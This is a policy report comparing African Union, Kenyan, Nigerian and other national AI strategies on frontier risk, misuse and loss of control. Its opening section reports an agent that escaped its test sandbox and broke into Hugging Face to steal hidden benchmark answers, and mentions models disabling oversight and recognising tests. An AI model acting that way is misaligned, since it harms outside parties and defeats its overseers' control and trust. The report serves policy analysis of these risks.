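# How African Union, Indian and Latin American AI strategies treat frontier and catastrophic risk

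## The documents compared and the risks looked for

Since 2023 the African Union, India and governments across Africa and Latin America have published plans, official advice, joint statements and draft laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, so these documents largely concern imported technology. This report examines how they treat two dangers, that people could lose control of advanced AI systems and that people could deliberately use such systems to do harm on a very large scale. Whether a government has dealt with either danger depends on what counts as dealing with it and on the kind of document it has issued.

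### The dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing prose, producing software and interpreting images. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in October 2023, when Latin American ministers agreed the first of their regional texts on AI. By July 2026 GPT-4 was long out of date, and OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule about "frontier AI" therefore applies to different models each year, even if nobody amends it.

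Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential systems across a society or the world. An attack that shut down a country's electricity and payment systems for weeks would qualify, but a faulty credit-scoring model that led lenders to wrongly reject thousands of borrowers would not. The term concerns only the size of the harm, and there is a separate standard classification for how the harm comes about.

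The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It is the current edition of a scientific review that governments launched at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.

Malicious use ranges from scams and fake intimate images to cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Large-scale misuse, the most severe kind, is the deliberate use of AI to harm very many people. An example would be someone with no laboratory training using a model to produce and release a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. At the low end, a self-described youth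 organisation used ChatGPT to write comments around Ghana's presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) also counts that case as malicious use, though it was far from catastrophic.

A malfunction occurs when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Most malfunctions are mundane, such as invented facts or broken code, but loss of control also counts as one. Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through society and can occur without an attacker or a fault. The two covered in the 2026 edition are labour market disruption and the weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

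"Systemic risk" can mislead anyone comparing policy texts because it has two meanings. Most of the African, Indian and Latin American drafters use it for harm that spreads through markets or society. The European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable models, which comes close to catastrophic risk, and a legislator who borrows from the Act may intend this second meaning.

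The groups are also broader than they look. Segun and colleagues, researchers and practitioners from Africa, take the three groups from the 2025 edition and apply them to African experience. Under malicious use they include police use of facial recognition against government critics and the growing hold of American and Chinese companies over Africa's cloud computing, so the same heading can cover a pathogen and a data-centre investment. The 2025 edition itself had a wider scope than its successor and included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

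Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible, and they set out three conditions. The system must have the capability to undermine human control, for instance by concealing what it does or copying itself to other computers. It must also have a propensity to use that capability, either because someone directed it to or because training left it with goals its developers did not intend. Finally, people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so, perhaps connected to a power grid with permission to run code or move money.

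Developers largely determine whether the first two conditions are met. The third depends partly on governments, which can decide what their ministries and utilities may connect to an AI system. A country with no frontier developer can therefore still write a useful rule about loss of control. Experts disagree about whether such a rule is needed. Some think that even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

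An incident in July 2026 gives a small and partial example. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on a benchmark of software break-ins, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking. The AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself) escaped its closed environment and reached the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the word, saying that the agent had a task and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it because the agent's behaviour had gone so far beyond what OpenAI intended.

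The incident meets only half of the definition above. The agent acted against its developers' intentions, but nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that its staff were unable to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue. Hugging Face reported limited damage, though OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also entered other companies' systems.

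### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They had seen models disable oversight in simulations and recognise when they were being tested, but mostly in laboratories and in crude forms. That part of their assessment is now out of date, because the Hugging Face break-in happened on live systems a few months later. The break-in did not, however, involve the sustained evasion of human control that the severe scenarios require.

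*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents' ability at software work by the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that agents could reliably complete coding tasks of about half an hour in 2025, up from under ten minutes a year before. METR (2026) said in January 2026 that its test suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

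These figures matter for judging the older texts fairly. When African ministers endorsed the continental strategy in July 2024, no agent could work alone for hours and break into another company's computers. Strategies that treated such an agent as remote reflected the systems that existed at the time. However, the governments at Bletchley Park had already put misuse and problems of control on record in November 2023. From 2025 onwards, a document's date is a steadily weaker excuse for treating these risks as remote.

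### The documents and their legal force

Latin American officials tend to name a declaration after the city where they signed it, so two names each refer to two texts. One "Santiago Declaration" is the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, a regional summit of ministers and senior officials. It dates from October 2023 and concerns the ethics of AI. The other is the *Santiago Declaration* (2024) of the Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments used it to adopt a regional digital agenda, eLAC2026, in November 2024. AI is one subject in that agenda, alongside internet access, digital trade and online public services.

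"Montevideo Declaration" can refer to two documents. Latin American researchers issued the first on 10 March 2023, without government backing. The ministers in Santiago drew on it for two paragraphs of their ethics text and credited it in footnotes. The second is the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), which ministers agreed in October 2024 at the region's second summit on AI ethics, as the sequel to the Santiago text. Citations of "Montevideo" in texts from 2023 therefore refer to the researchers' declaration.

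The types of document differ a good deal in force. A strategy sets out a government's aims and actions but creates no legal duties, so nobody can sue if a ministry misses a target. Guidelines are official advice on how people should develop, use or regulate AI. They have no legal force either, although a regulator can later turn them into binding rules.

A declaration is a joint political statement, and its verbs usually show how little the signatories meant to commit to. In Santiago in 2023, the ministers agreed to begin analysing whether they needed new legal frameworks. In Montevideo, they approved a roadmap as a tool for strengthening dialogue and stressed each country's power to set policy according to its own interests and priorities.

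A bill is the only one of the four that can lead to enforceable duties, fines and a regulator with powers. It has no force until a legislature passes it, and in the meantime a modest strategy with a budget may change more.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Type | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental AI Strategy | African Union | July 2024 | Strategy | Not binding on member states |
| National AI Policy | Government of Rwanda | April 2023 | Strategy | No legal duties |
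| National AI Strategy | Government of Nigeria | August 2024 (draft) | Strategy | No legal duties |
| National AI Policy Framework | Government of South Africa | August 2024 | Strategy | No legal duties |
| National AI Strategy 2025–2030 | Government of Kenya | March 2025 | Strategy | No legal duties |
| AI Governance Guidelines | Government of India | November 2025 | Guidelines | Advice; existing laws still apply |
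| Santiago Declaration (AI ethics) | Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe | October 2023 | Declaration | Political commitment |
| Montevideo Declaration (ministers) | Second regional ministerial summit on AI ethics | October 2024 | Declaration | Political commitment |
| Santiago Declaration (digital agenda) | Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean | November 2024 | Declaration | Political commitment |
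| Bill 2338/2023 | Brazilian Senate | May 2023; Senate approval December 2024 | Bill | No force before enactment |
| Bill 16821-19 | Government of Chile | May 2024 | Bill | No force before enactment |

The Rwandan and South African documents have "policy" in their titles, but this report counts them as strategies because they set aims without creating duties.

### Four questions for each document

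This comparison covers whether each document names the risk, explains how it could come about, proposes a measure against it, and makes a particular body responsible. Searching for the word "catastrophic" would be a poor test, because a document can use the word without doing anything about the risk, or describe the danger exactly in other terms.

A typical strategy might include a sentence like this invented one: "The Ministry will promote safe and responsible AI and address the risks of advanced systems, including their misuse." Misuse is mentioned by name, so the first answer is yes for that danger. It is no for loss of control, because "the risks of advanced systems" could refer to almost anything. The drafter doesn't explain who might misuse AI or for what purpose. "Promote" and "address" are intentions, and no official could tell from them what to do. A ministry is named as the responsible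 body, but its job is so vague that nobody could show it had failed, so a generous reader would give half a point.

Suppose the drafter had instead written, "Because AI agents have acted outside their instructions, the national cybersecurity agency will check that operators can shut an agent down before any utility connects it to the grid." That sentence would get a yes on all four questions for loss of control, even though it contains neither "loss of control" nor "frontier". The four questions cover only what a government has written, not whether it would work. The agency might lack the staff, for example, or a shutdown test might fail to catch an agent that recognises tests.

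Four "no" answers also need careful interpretation, because the absence of a risk from a text is weak evidence of what a government believes. A communications ministry that writes a plan for skills and data centres may leave weapons and sabotage to the security services, whose papers are not public. A declaration needs the consent of many governments, so a subject that only a few of them care about is easily left out.

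Drafters also borrow from earlier documents. The ministers in Santiago acknowledge in a footnote that they took their list of principles for AI policy from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. UNESCO's member states adopted that text in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. If the list omits frontier models, the omission may reflect its source more than the ministers' views.

Some direct evidence suggests that officials know more about these risks than their strategies contain. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated experts to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, whose report has a full section on loss of control. India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of its forewords and listed thresholds for dangerous capabilities among the practical approaches the report describes. This makes ignorance a less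 likely explanation for the strategies' silence on these risks, but it does not prove that the governments share the worry. The panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues state that they do not speak for any government.

When a document doesn't mention a risk, the omission is better evidence about a government's preparation than about its officials' concern. An official may be privately very worried about a runaway AI agent, but if no document gives anyone the job of dealing with one, that official still has to work out whom to call. Segun and colleagues found that African countries had computer incident response teams, which deal with ordinary hacking, but that none of these teams hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office.

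## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has the widest reach of any African document on AI. The African Union (AU) expects each of its 55 member states to turn it into a national strategy. Most of the strategy's sixty-odd pages cover farming, health, schools, data centres, skills and investment, while about two cover safety and security. The strategy never uses the phrase "loss of control" and mentions "existential risks" once, in a recommendation about taking part in international debates.

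### How the AU wrote it

Work on the strategy began in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A committee of communications ministers, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, asked for a working group on AI to study a common African position, a training framework and a think tank. The same committee approved an outline in Addis Ababa in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. The AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed the outline and told the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had a draft by May. The Executive Council adopted the final text in Accra at its session of 18 and 19 July, only three months after the consultations.

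The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's influence is clear in the text, which treats its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI as a global framework, recommends its method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems, and bases much of the section on media literacy on a UNESCO policy brief. Between May and July, the number of action areas rose from fourteen to fifteen with the addition of information integrity and media literacy.

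UNESCO's involvement may help explain why the strategy gives ethics so much more room than safety, but it doesn't fully explain the gap on loss of control. The UNESCO principles that the drafters list include human autonomy and the prevention of harm, and either could have led to a rule about systems that their operators cannot stop. The drafters also did not all come from the ethics field, as the acknowledgements name staff of AFRIPOL, the AU's police cooperation body, and of the AU's centre for research on terrorism.

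### The ten risks

The strategy's main list of risks, in section 1.4.2, has ten entries in four groups. The environmental group has one entry, which covers several problems. Training and running AI systems uses a lot of energy and adds to carbon emissions, data centres need fresh water for cooling in regions that may already be short of it, and discarded equipment becomes electronic waste.

The Continental AI Strategy lists bias and privacy under "system-level risks". An AI system can worsen inequality if it learns from biased data or if an institution uses it where discrimination already exists. Systems that process personal data can expose it, and the strategy specifically identifies children, women and girls as existing targets of cybercrime and scams. "System-level risks" does not fit either meaning of "systemic risk", though the two terms are easily confused.

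The "structural" group comes closer to the usual meaning of systemic risk. Its four entries are wider inequality between men and women, job losses from automation, the divide between people with and without access to AI, and generative AI's use of other people's intellectual property.

The last group, "risks to African values", has an entry on misinformation and hate speech that damage social cohesion, one on democracy and human rights, and one on the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The democracy entry covers election manipulation, unlawful surveillance and influence from AI developed by companies outside Africa. In the May draft, this influence was a threat to "democratic sovereignty". By July the phrase had changed to "national sovereignty", which an undemocratic government can also want to protect.

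Outside influence is the entry closest to a loss of control, but it concerns African states losing control to foreign companies. None of the ten entries involves an AI system acting against the people running it. Several of the harms could affect millions of people, and most were already visible in 2024, but none involves mass death or the collapse of essential systems.

The list is still much broader than the AU's earlier work. In 2021 its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and its expert panel on emerging technologies published *AI for Africa*. According to the African Union's summary, the report dealt with job losses and with ways to create jobs by using AI in farming, health care, finance, transport, water management and mining. It emphasised skills, infrastructure, research, regulation and partnerships. Agency staff later contributed to the continental strategy, which kept these development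 aims and added a separate section on safety.

### Safety as information security

Section 2.4.4.2 of the strategy, "Addressing AI Safety and Security", opens by defining AI systems as safe and secure when unauthorised or malicious people cannot get into them, when no data breaches occur, and when operators promptly find, fix and isolate any security breach. These are the aims of ordinary information security. Because the definition is about keeping outsiders out, an AI system could meet it while pursuing a goal its operators never gave it.

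The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows a limit of this definition. It fits the incident from the side of Hugging Face, which had to find and contain an intruder. But OpenAI's own agent had got out of its closed test environment without anyone breaking into the company, and the AU's definition contains no condition that this would violate.

The strategy uses the word "safety" more broadly in the paragraphs that follow. It discusses threats to democracy, the economy and daily life, and says governments should continuously assess the risks of machine learning. But the section offers no other definition, and a ministry that used this one to work out what "safe AI" required would probably assign the job to its cybersecurity staff.

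### What the drafters took from the UK papers

The section then lists three classes of threat (digital, political and physical) and cites the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in a footnote. The annex, which draws partly on intelligence assessments, belongs to a three-part report the UK government published before the Bletchley Park summit. The main part, *Frontier AI*, is a longer discussion paper on what the most capable models could do and what might go wrong.

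The AU's three entries follow the summary at the top of the annex almost word for word.

| Class of threat | Kept from the annex | Added by the AU | Dropped by the AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation, child sexual abuse images | Gender-based violence through technology; illegal surveillance | The judgement that these risks were the likeliest, and would do most harm, up to 2025 |
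| Political | Synthetic media that erode democratic engagement and trust in government | Nothing | The forecast that the risk would grow as more people used the technology |
| Physical | Generative AI built into physical systems, including critical infrastructure | Military systems | The forecast that the risk would probably rise |

The AU's drafters did more than copy. They added illegal surveillance, which a government carries out against its own citizens and which British officials had not listed among their digital risks. They also added military risks, which the British had excluded from the annex, and followed the list with a short passage on autonomous weapons and on AI that could escalate a conflict.

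The AU strategy takes its threats from the annex but defines "safety and security" far more narrowly. The annex defines the term as the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population", and loss of control would fit easily under "autonomy".

The strategy's more serious omissions are from the body of the annex, where the UK government warns that generative AI can help violent groups assemble knowledge for attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. Attackers would still have to obtain components and equipment and learn practical skills that written instructions don't convey, but these barriers were already falling, and AI could make them fall faster. The annex also covers terrorists' use of AI for propaganda, recruitment, weapons development and planning, and describes how a large organisation that used AI badly in critical systems could set off a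 chain of failures.

None of this appears in the AU text. The simplest explanation is that the drafters worked from the summary, which doesn't include these three points. This is a guess, but it doesn't assume that they deliberately left out biological weapons.

The strategy also omits the annex's time limit. British officials had limited their assessment to the period up to 2025 because the technology was hard to predict, and they thought generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by then. The AU's strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, so its list of threats comes from a forecast that extended only to the year the strategy began. British officials had also warned readers to expect threats that nobody had anticipated. The AU's list omits this warning, although the strategy does call for continuous assessment.

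The annex doesn't deal with loss of control, so the AU strategy's drafters had no lines on it to cut. The closest the annex comes is a reference to unanticipated risks from the "lack of predictability of AI systems". The main paper has a section on loss of control. That section predates the UK government's April 2025 update to the web versions of both papers, since *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK government's announcement of the report, already listed loss of control among the main paper's subjects. The AU strategy cites only the annex, and the term "frontier AI" appears in the strategy only in the web address in that footnote.

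In the main paper, the UK government describes two ways people could lose control. They might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes costly or risky. Or an AI system might itself act to reduce human control, if it were both disposed and able to do so. In 2023 the government saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as manipulating people and finding weaknesses in software, but judged them too weak to pose significant risks. It called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

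The drafters could reasonably have left a disputed and hypothetical risk out of a development strategy, but that reason is weaker for leaving out the gradual handover of decisions to software. Elsewhere in the strategy, the African Union encourages governments to use AI for welfare payments, tax collection, policing, utilities and traffic management. A government that did all of this would involve software in much of its daily work, and would need to know how to run those services without it. The drafters recommend starting with small experimental projects. These would limit the damage from an early mistake, but their stated purpose is to demonstrate the benefits of AI.

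Of the main paper's three risk headings, the AU strategy covers societal harms well, listing bias, job losses and the spread of false information. It covers misuse only in part, including cyberattacks and disinformation but not biological or chemical weapons. It includes nothing on loss of control.

### Changes between May and July 2024

The African Union's final text, from July, is better organised than the draft but omits several of its passages on safety. An annex to the draft separated narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from "strong" AI, which could perform the full range of human cognitive tasks and did not yet exist. The final text has only a general definition of AI. That definition mentions machines that "operate autonomously", but the strategy has no term for a future system much more capable than the chatbots of 2024.

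The drafters also removed a plan for a shared knowledge base on AI safety and security, and a recommendation to regulate AI-based surveillance, particularly where it hampers human rights defenders. They replaced the surveillance recommendation with one on protecting children online. The final text still describes illegal surveillance as a threat, without proposing a specific rule against it.

The drafters also changed who would speak for Africa. In May they proposed an "African Alliance on AI", a political bloc that would lead the continent's part in global debates and decisions on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". In July they gave the role to the AU Commission and removed the reference to decision-making. Unlike the proposed alliance, the Commission already existed, so a body was responsible for the task from the start. The drafters rewrote the sentence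 but kept the phrase about existential risks. They may have done so on purpose, or nobody may have objected to it.

### Loss of control and the four questions

That phrase is the only basis for saying that the AU names loss of control as a danger. Existential risks could include loss of control, but also an engineered pandemic, and the strategy does not specify which. A strict reader would say that it does not name the danger, and a generous one might give it half a point. The strategy clearly does not explain the danger, because it does not describe how people could lose control of an AI system or what would follow.

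The strategy also contains no measure aimed at loss of control, except arguably the AU Commission's task of representing Africa in a debate. That task makes the Commission a responsible body only in a limited sense. It would have no role under the strategy if, for example, an AI agent in a finance ministry stopped following instructions.

Two other passages could cover frontier risk. In one, the African Union asks its Commission to conduct African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI to African people, societies, economies, labour markets and value systems, "and their futures". In the other, the strategy suggests funding such work through research grants, fellowships and university chairs. A researcher could plausibly apply for that money to study loss of control. But the listed subjects suggest a focus on jobs and culture, and the parallel passage in the governance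 section refers to long-term "ethical" risks, so a funding committee could follow the wording without supporting any work on loss of control.

In the other passage, which is new in the July text, the AU asks member states to develop regulatory instruments for the "safety and security challenges of advanced and complex AI Systems". This passage is the more promising of the two because it calls for rules and gives the job to governments that can make them. But the strategy defines neither "advanced" nor "complex". A legislator could comply by taking the words to mean frontier models and requiring, for instance, that a ministry be able to shut down any AI agent it uses. A legislator who applied the strategy's own definition of safety would also comply, but the result would be another cybersecurity rule.

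The Continental AI Strategy reports that in 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's human rights body, called on member states to maintain human control over AI and wanted that requirement codified as a human rights principle. This resolution is the closest African precedent in the document for a rule on loss of control, and it would have been a better basis for a measure than either of these passages. The strategy includes it in a survey of earlier initiatives but proposes no action based on it.

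The Continental AI Strategy also proposes an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. This would provide a check before development, which few of the strategy's other measures do. The strategy does not specify whether the board could refuse an application or what would happen to a group that never applied. The companies that build frontier models are mostly in the United States and China, and because the strategy has no legal force, it gives them no reason to apply.

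Some of the Continental AI Strategy's more routine proposals might do more in practice. The strategy proposes public registers of the AI systems in use in member states, including any incidents. A ministry could use them to report that its AI agent had exceeded its instructions. The strategy also proposes standards for government purchases of AI. These could require a tested way to switch a system off, but the stated aim is AI that is "fair, just and inclusive".

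### The promised institutions

The AU promises four measures that directly concern safety: an expert group, a centre of excellence, an annual conference and a five-year implementation plan. The expert group would assess how AI affects peace and security in Africa and help the continent take part in global AI governance. The annual conference on AI safety and security would bring together member states, international organisations and companies to build capacity and discuss solutions.

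The centre of excellence would have the most room to study loss of control. It would analyse risks in the digital space and risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. A team studying a power grid might well ask what would happen if an AI agent with access to it went wrong. The centre would not be an AI safety institute in the usual sense, because the Continental AI Strategy does not task it with testing models. It would probably depend on developers and foreign governments for evidence about the models themselves.

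The May draft referred to an appendix with targets, a schedule and costs, and put the money required at "ZZZ million", evidently a placeholder. The final text, which the Executive Council adopted, gives no cost figure. Instead, the AU asked its Commission to write a five-year implementation plan that would take account of the differences between member states.

The African Union's timetable has two phases. The first covers 2025 and 2026, when all activities should begin and the AU should set up an advisory board on AI and designate centres of excellence. Work on all four promises should therefore at least have started by December 2026. The timetable is evidence only of what the AU intended in 2024, not of whether the Commission has kept to it.

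The strategy is due for review in 2027, and its main projects start in 2028. The review is meant to refine indicators and improve implementation, so it would need a wider brief to add loss of control to the risk list. For now, the AU is working from a list of threats that British officials drew up in 2023, when the AI agents they described often got stuck in loops.

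## National strategies in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa

By March 2025, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa all had at least a framework or a draft of the national strategy that the AU expects from its members. Rwanda had published its policy more than a year before the AU published its continental strategy. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, compared nine African countries, including these four, and found that none had adopted a comprehensive AI law by July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, produced that overview with the group AI Safety Nigeria.

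### Kenya

Kenya's strategy, the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), is the most settled of the four. More than 500 people attended its launch in Nairobi on 27 March 2025, according to *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, a page from the German development-cooperation site BMZ Digital.Global. The government has since adopted a roadmap to implement it. Buza and Taha report that in July 2026 the government was also consulting the public on a separate policy for AI and emerging technologies.

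The ministry's team held interviews, focus groups and town halls and ran an online survey. The strategy then sets out eight "key concerns", which the ministry attributes to Kenya's citizens:

- job losses
- unequal access to technology
- privacy and foreign companies' use of Kenyan data
- bias, surveillance and lack of public trust
- weak regulation
- falling behind in the global AI race
- fair and efficient public services
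- the energy that AI uses

Some of these are closer to hopes than risks, such as the wish for Kenyans to produce AI as well as consume it. None involves an AI system acting against the people who run it.

The ministry's concern about weak regulation is the closest it comes to discussing loss of control over AI systems. It warns that AI development could outpace the government's ability to govern it, which would lead to misuse and harm, but operators may still fully control their systems in that scenario. Elsewhere the ministry uses "control" for people's power over their personal data and for Kenya's power over how foreign technology affects its society. The AU's strategy has the same emphasis.

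The ministry mentions "safety" when explaining why Kenya needs an AI strategy. It wants developers to build applications with local data and talent while "ensuring safety, responsibility, and alignment with international human rights standards". It doesn't define safety there, but in the executive summary it relies on data sovereignty, a cybersecurity framework and ethical oversight to make Kenya's AI "secure and equitable", so a reader would probably take safety to mean much the same things. "Alignment" here means respect for human rights law, whereas AI researchers generally use it for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend.

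The ministry's table of definitions describes large language models as "advanced AI models" and has entries for generative AI and for small language models that run on modest hardware. It has no entry for frontier models, general-purpose models or AI agents. In a later passage, the ministry describes AI systems as designed to make decisions "with minimal human intervention", and presents this as a capability, not a hazard.

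Based on the introduction, the definitions and the eight concerns, the answers to four questions about loss of control are therefore "no". Misuse gets slightly more coverage, because the introduction lists automated cyberattacks among the threats that Kenya should guard against.

Kenya's AI Bill, introduced in the Senate in February 2026, goes further. It would apply to companies that provide AI systems, organisations that deploy them and people who use them, so a Kenyan bank that bought an American model would have duties of its own. According to Buza and Taha, the bill would require risk and human rights impact assessments, human oversight, record-keeping, and safeguards for robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. It would also create an Office of the AI Commissioner and an advisory committee.

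The human oversight provision in Kenya's bill is the one most relevant to loss of control. A strict version would require a bank to show that an employee could interrupt an AI agent partway through a series of payments, while a weak version might only require someone to sign off on the results after the money had gone. The bill had not become law by July 2026, so the commissioner's office it would create did not exist. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, but the bill does not list model testing among the tasks of either of its two bodies.

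### Nigeria's strategy and its status

The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy is a draft that grew out of a four-day workshop with more than 120 participants in April 2024. The ministry published a finished version for 2025 to 2029 in September 2025.

The strategy's status became less clear in March 2026, when the minister, Bosun Tijani, told a conference in Lagos that it would go to the National Assembly within one or two weeks for final approval, according to The Unknown Nigeria Blog (2026). Tech Economy, a Nigerian news site, also described the approval as pending. Buza and Taha, whose information runs to July 2026, record no vote and classify the strategy as published and non-binding.

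Nigeria's government is using its national AI strategy without waiting for the Assembly to approve it. In April 2026 its National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) published *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy*, which lists results including six Nigerian language models and support for 45 researchers and startups. As of the end of 2026, there is no sign that the Assembly has approved the strategy. Approval could strengthen its political standing, but the ministry is already working on skills and language models.

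### Nigeria's 25 risks

The 2024 draft contains the clearest reference to extreme risk in any of the four countries' texts. A figure in the risk chapter sorts 25 "risk factors" into economic, ethical, societal and "AI Model" groups. They include "Existential Risks", "Goal alignment risk" and "AI Arms Race", along with a shortage of skills and "Unable to quantify ROI", meaning that a company can't tell whether its investment in AI has paid off.

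Goal alignment matters most here because Bengio and colleagues treat unintended goals as one reason a system may tend to undermine human control. A reader of "Goal alignment risk" and "Existential Risks" together could reasonably conclude that the drafters had loss of control in mind.

The drafters scored the factors for probability and impact and plotted most of them on a grid, but the risk chapter doesn't explain what an existential risk is, how one might come about or why it received its score. The category of goal alignment comes from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, which counts "goal misalignment" among the ethical risks that a country faces. The drafters also used lists by KPMG and McKinsey and a World Economic Forum survey of companies' risk officers. The natural audience for such lists is businesses deciding whether to adopt AI, which would explain why uncertain return on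 investment appears alongside existential risk.

The draft states that nations with inclusive strategies and enough investment will use AI "to win". In support, it cites "A Race to Extinction", a *Harvard International Review* article that warns against such a race and whose subtitle blames competition between great powers for making AI existentially dangerous. The citation suggests that the drafters did not read closely about the subject.

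The drafters do propose detailed countermeasures for a different list of six risks, all to the strategy's own success: too little money, too few skilled workers, ethical concerns, data breaches, slow adoption by companies, and technology that changes too fast. They rate only "Ethical Concerns" as "Extreme", the highest level, and define it as public distrust of AI because of bias and privacy violations. Their remedies include ethics principles, clear regulation and campaigns to promote trust. None of the countermeasures for these six risks would help if an AI system pursued the wrong goal.

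### What Nigeria took from foreign frameworks

The Nigerian draft relies most heavily on the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Under the framework's four functions, an organisation sets up rules and responsibilities ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), tests and tracks the risks ("measure"), and acts on the most important ones ("manage"). The draft suggests that a country could do the same.

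According to Nigeria's draft, NIST gives a trustworthy system six characteristics: validity, security, privacy, transparency, interpretability and fairness, some of them paired with a related quality. NIST's own list, from January 2023, has a seventh, "safe". Under that item, NIST recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour, or to have a person intervene. The drafters probably left it out by accident while summarising, but it would have given Nigeria a ready-made measure against loss of control from a source they already trusted.

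The word "safety" does appear elsewhere in the draft, as part of "technical robustness and safety", one of the principles the drafters suggest for a national code of AI ethics. They also recommend learning from safety practice in transport and health care, and list testing, monitoring and "human oversight and intervention" among the best tools available. These are sensible measures against any kind of malfunction, but no official has the job of applying them to a particular system.

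The April 2024 workshop also had a "Safety and Regulation" group, one of eight. In the conclusion, the drafters explain how the strategy took up the goals of the other seven groups, but the safety group appears only in the accompanying figure.

This text calls AI a "general-purpose technology", an economist's term for inventions with uses across the whole economy. The term does not refer to general-purpose models. The South African text uses it in the same way.

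The September 2025 version seems to group risks much as the draft did. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes a planned framework for economic, ethical, societal and technical risks, which closely match the draft's four groups. It is unclear from this description whether the September version also kept "Existential Risks" and "Goal alignment risk".

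The bibliography of NCAIR's 2025 *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* still lists the PwC, NIST, KPMG, McKinsey and World Economic Forum sources, with access dates of 13 June 2024. Those dates were more than a year before publication, and AI agents improved a great deal in that time. Buza and Taha report that the 2025 text also refers to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and to the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement governments issued at the 2023 summit. The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of these sources that is mainly about frontier AI.

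### Nigeria's proposed bodies and the rules already in force

The 2024 draft proposes two bodies and a framework that could assign responsibility for AI risk. An AI Ethics Expert Group would advise on ethical principles and oversee how developers apply them. An AI Governance Regulatory Body would enforce ethical standards, settle disputes and review particular uses of AI. A National AI Risk Management Framework would set out how to identify, assess and reduce "safety and security risks". The OECD's summary of the 2025 text also includes all three.

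The regulator is the most important of these for loss of control, since it could examine an AI agent before a ministry deployed it. But the strategy calls it an "independent body" in one sentence and a "cross-functional AI governance group" in the next. A cross-functional group usually consists of people from the ministries concerned, so it may lack an independent regulator's power to overrule them. The chapter that should have settled such matters has headings for governance, deadlines, monitoring and funding, but no text under them.

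According to Buza and Taha, neither the ethics group nor the regulator existed in July 2026. They do not record a finished risk framework either. Two other bodies existed by then, but neither has a regulator's powers. NCAIR, set up in November 2020, handles research, training and governance. The National AI Trust, set up in February 2025, brings together ten experts and government ministers.

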